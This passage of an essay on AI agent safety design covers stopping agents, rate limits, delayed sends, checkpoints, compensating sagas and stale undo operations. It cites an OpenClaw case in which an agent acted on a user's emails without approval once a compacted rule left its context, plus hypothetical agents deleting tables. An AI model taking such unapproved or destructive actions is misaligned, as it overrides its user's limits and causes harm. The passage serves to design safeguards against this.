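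Other products make a similar distinction. Replit's *Message Queue* describes follow-up messages that wait for the agent to finish its current turn, and a separate Stop button that interrupts it. A user in a hurry might well type "stop" into the chat box instead of pressing the button, so it would be safer for software to treat any message that begins with "stop" as a command to interrupt the agent.

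Like the messages, the instruction to ask first was text in the conversation, so it worked only while it was in the model's context and the model followed it. OpenClaw now reminds the agent to save important notes before compaction, but the agent still has to identify a rule as important. A permission setting that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have survived compaction, because it would have been stored outside the conversation.

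### Limiting the damage before a stop

Yue called her trust in the agent a "rookie mistake", but even an attentive user can't stop an agent instantly. Designers can limit how much the agent does before a stop command reaches it.

The simplest method is to limit the agent's total effect. If Yue's agent had needed fresh permission to move more than 50 emails a day, she would have lost track of at most 50, however long she took to reach her computer. The limit should count emails, not commands, because one command can move many emails. It should also cover all of a user's agents together, since 100 agents with a limit of 50 each could move 5,000.

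A rate limit lowers r in the formula. If a stop takes 90 seconds to take effect, an agent that may delete only one table a minute would delete one or two of the 40 tables before it stopped. The whole job would take 40 minutes, which hardly matters for a database clean-up. For a job that needs thousands of legitimate changes, a person could check a sample and then raise the limit for that job alone.

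Another method is to hold outgoing actions for a while before releasing them. Suppose the agent writes 10 emails a minute and the software holds each one for a time D. If a person takes a time t to stop the agent, the number of wrong emails that go out is

r × (t − D)

or none if D is at least as long as t. With a 90-second stop, holding emails for one minute reduces the number that go out from 15 to 5, and holding them for two minutes reduces it to zero. The stop also has to cancel the emails that are still waiting, or they will go out after the agent has stopped. OpenClaw handles its own queue in this order, cancelling waiting requests first and then aborting the active run, so that a waiting request can't start while the session is shutting down.

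The information behind an action gets older while the action is held. With 6 relevant changes an hour, an email held for 10 minutes has a 63% chance of being out of date when it is sent, so the software should check the facts again before sending it. The delay also gives people time to veto emails, but this helps only if someone looks at them while they wait.

### Undoing what the agent has done

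Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions occur at random, 15 wrong actions have an 11% chance of including at least one, and 1,500 would include about 12. Claude classified each call using only the surrounding context it could see, and a reversible action can still be hard to undo.

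One way to undo an agent's changes is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the data saved before the agent acted. Suppose the company saved a copy of its database at 10:20, a minute before the agent deleted the 40 tables, and noticed the mistake at 11:00. Restoring the whole copy would bring back the billing table but erase 40 minutes of everyone else's work. Restoring only the billing table would be better, though it would still lack any changes made to it in the minute before the deletion.

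Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo effects outside the system that saved it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a rollback can restore a code repository while a sent message remains public. Only two of the 63 sources in their audit were clear about how to recover from a wrong action, though the others may have had methods that they didn't describe.

When restoring a copy isn't practical, the agent can take a new action that makes up for the old one. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this idea for long database transactions that would otherwise keep other users waiting. It proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other users' work can run in between. The database then guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed. The system normally compensates in reverse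 order, so if a saga fails after step 3, the system compensates for step 3, then step 2, then step 1.

Suppose a shop's agent mistakes a customer's question about the last bicycle in stock for an order. The bicycle costs $800. The agent takes three steps before an employee notices at 10:30 and has it compensate for them.

| Step | Compensation | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00: reserve the bicycle | Put it back on sale | Another customer saw "sold out" and bought a bicycle elsewhere |
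| 10:01: charge the customer $800 | Refund $800 | The shop has paid a $24 card fee |
| 10:02: email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read the first email and given away an old bicycle |

Afterwards, the shop's records are correct again, showing one bicycle in stock and a full refund. But the shop is $24 poorer and has lost an $800 sale. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation guarantees a consistent state, but that this state may differ from the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never happened.

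It is also meant to leave other transactions intact, even those that relied on the one it undoes. If the shop's stock software had ordered a replacement bicycle at 10:05, that order would stand, and the shop would soon have two bicycles. Someone would have to decide whether to cancel the replacement order.

Knight's loss shows the same limit on a larger scale. After Knight stopped the program, it still held billions of dollars of positions it didn't want. Its trades had also affected prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Selling the shares it had bought by mistake could not give other investors the prices they would have received without Knight's trades.

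The order of the steps affects how much compensation can achieve. arc42's *Saga Pattern* lists an irreversible action, such as an email, that comes too early among the ways a saga can fail. In the bicycle example, the agent could have left the confirmation until last and held it for half an hour before sending it. The employee would then have caught it before the customer read it.

### When the correction is out of date

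A person who undoes an action also relies on information that may be out of date. Suppose an agent enters a wrong bank account for a supplier at 10:00. At 10:10 a colleague notices and enters the right one, which the supplier opened last week. At 10:12 a reviewer whose screen last updated at 10:05 clicks "undo". The software restores the account that was on file before 10:00, which the supplier has closed, and the next payment fails.

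The compare-and-swap method prevents an undo from overwriting a later change. The software should undo the agent's change only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. If someone has changed the record since, the reviewer needs to see the new value before choosing what to do.

A correction can also arrive too early. In a case arc42 describes, a payment step times out, the system issues a refund, and the original charge then goes through. The software should therefore check whether the payment happened before trying to reverse it.

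A plain stop rarely needs a check that it is still necessary. If the agent has already corrected itself, an outdated stop usually wastes a few minutes, while checking every stop would delay the necessary ones. The exception is a job that is unsafe to leave half done.

Suppose an agent is updating a company's website. It has converted the customer database to a new format and is about to install the program that reads the new format. If it halts now, the old program can't read the database and the website goes down. Finishing would take one minute and undoing the conversion would take ten. If the user stopped the agent because of a spelling mistake on the new website, the agent should finish. If the new program would expose customers' addresses, the agent should undo the conversion, even though the website will be down for those ten minutes.

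The agent may lack information about why the user wants it to stop, so it helps to offer two controls. One halts everything at once. The other lets the agent continue to the next safe point that the designer marked in advance, such as the moment when the database and the program match again. If safe points are five minutes apart, the second control adds a wait of two and a half minutes on average, and an agent that takes 10 actions a minute completes about 25 more during that wait. Designers can shorten the wait by dividing a job into smaller parts that each leave the system in working order.

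Knight had no such reason to keep its program running. The program had already filled the customers' orders, so every further trade on them was a mistake. Halting it immediately would have been right even before anyone understood the cause.
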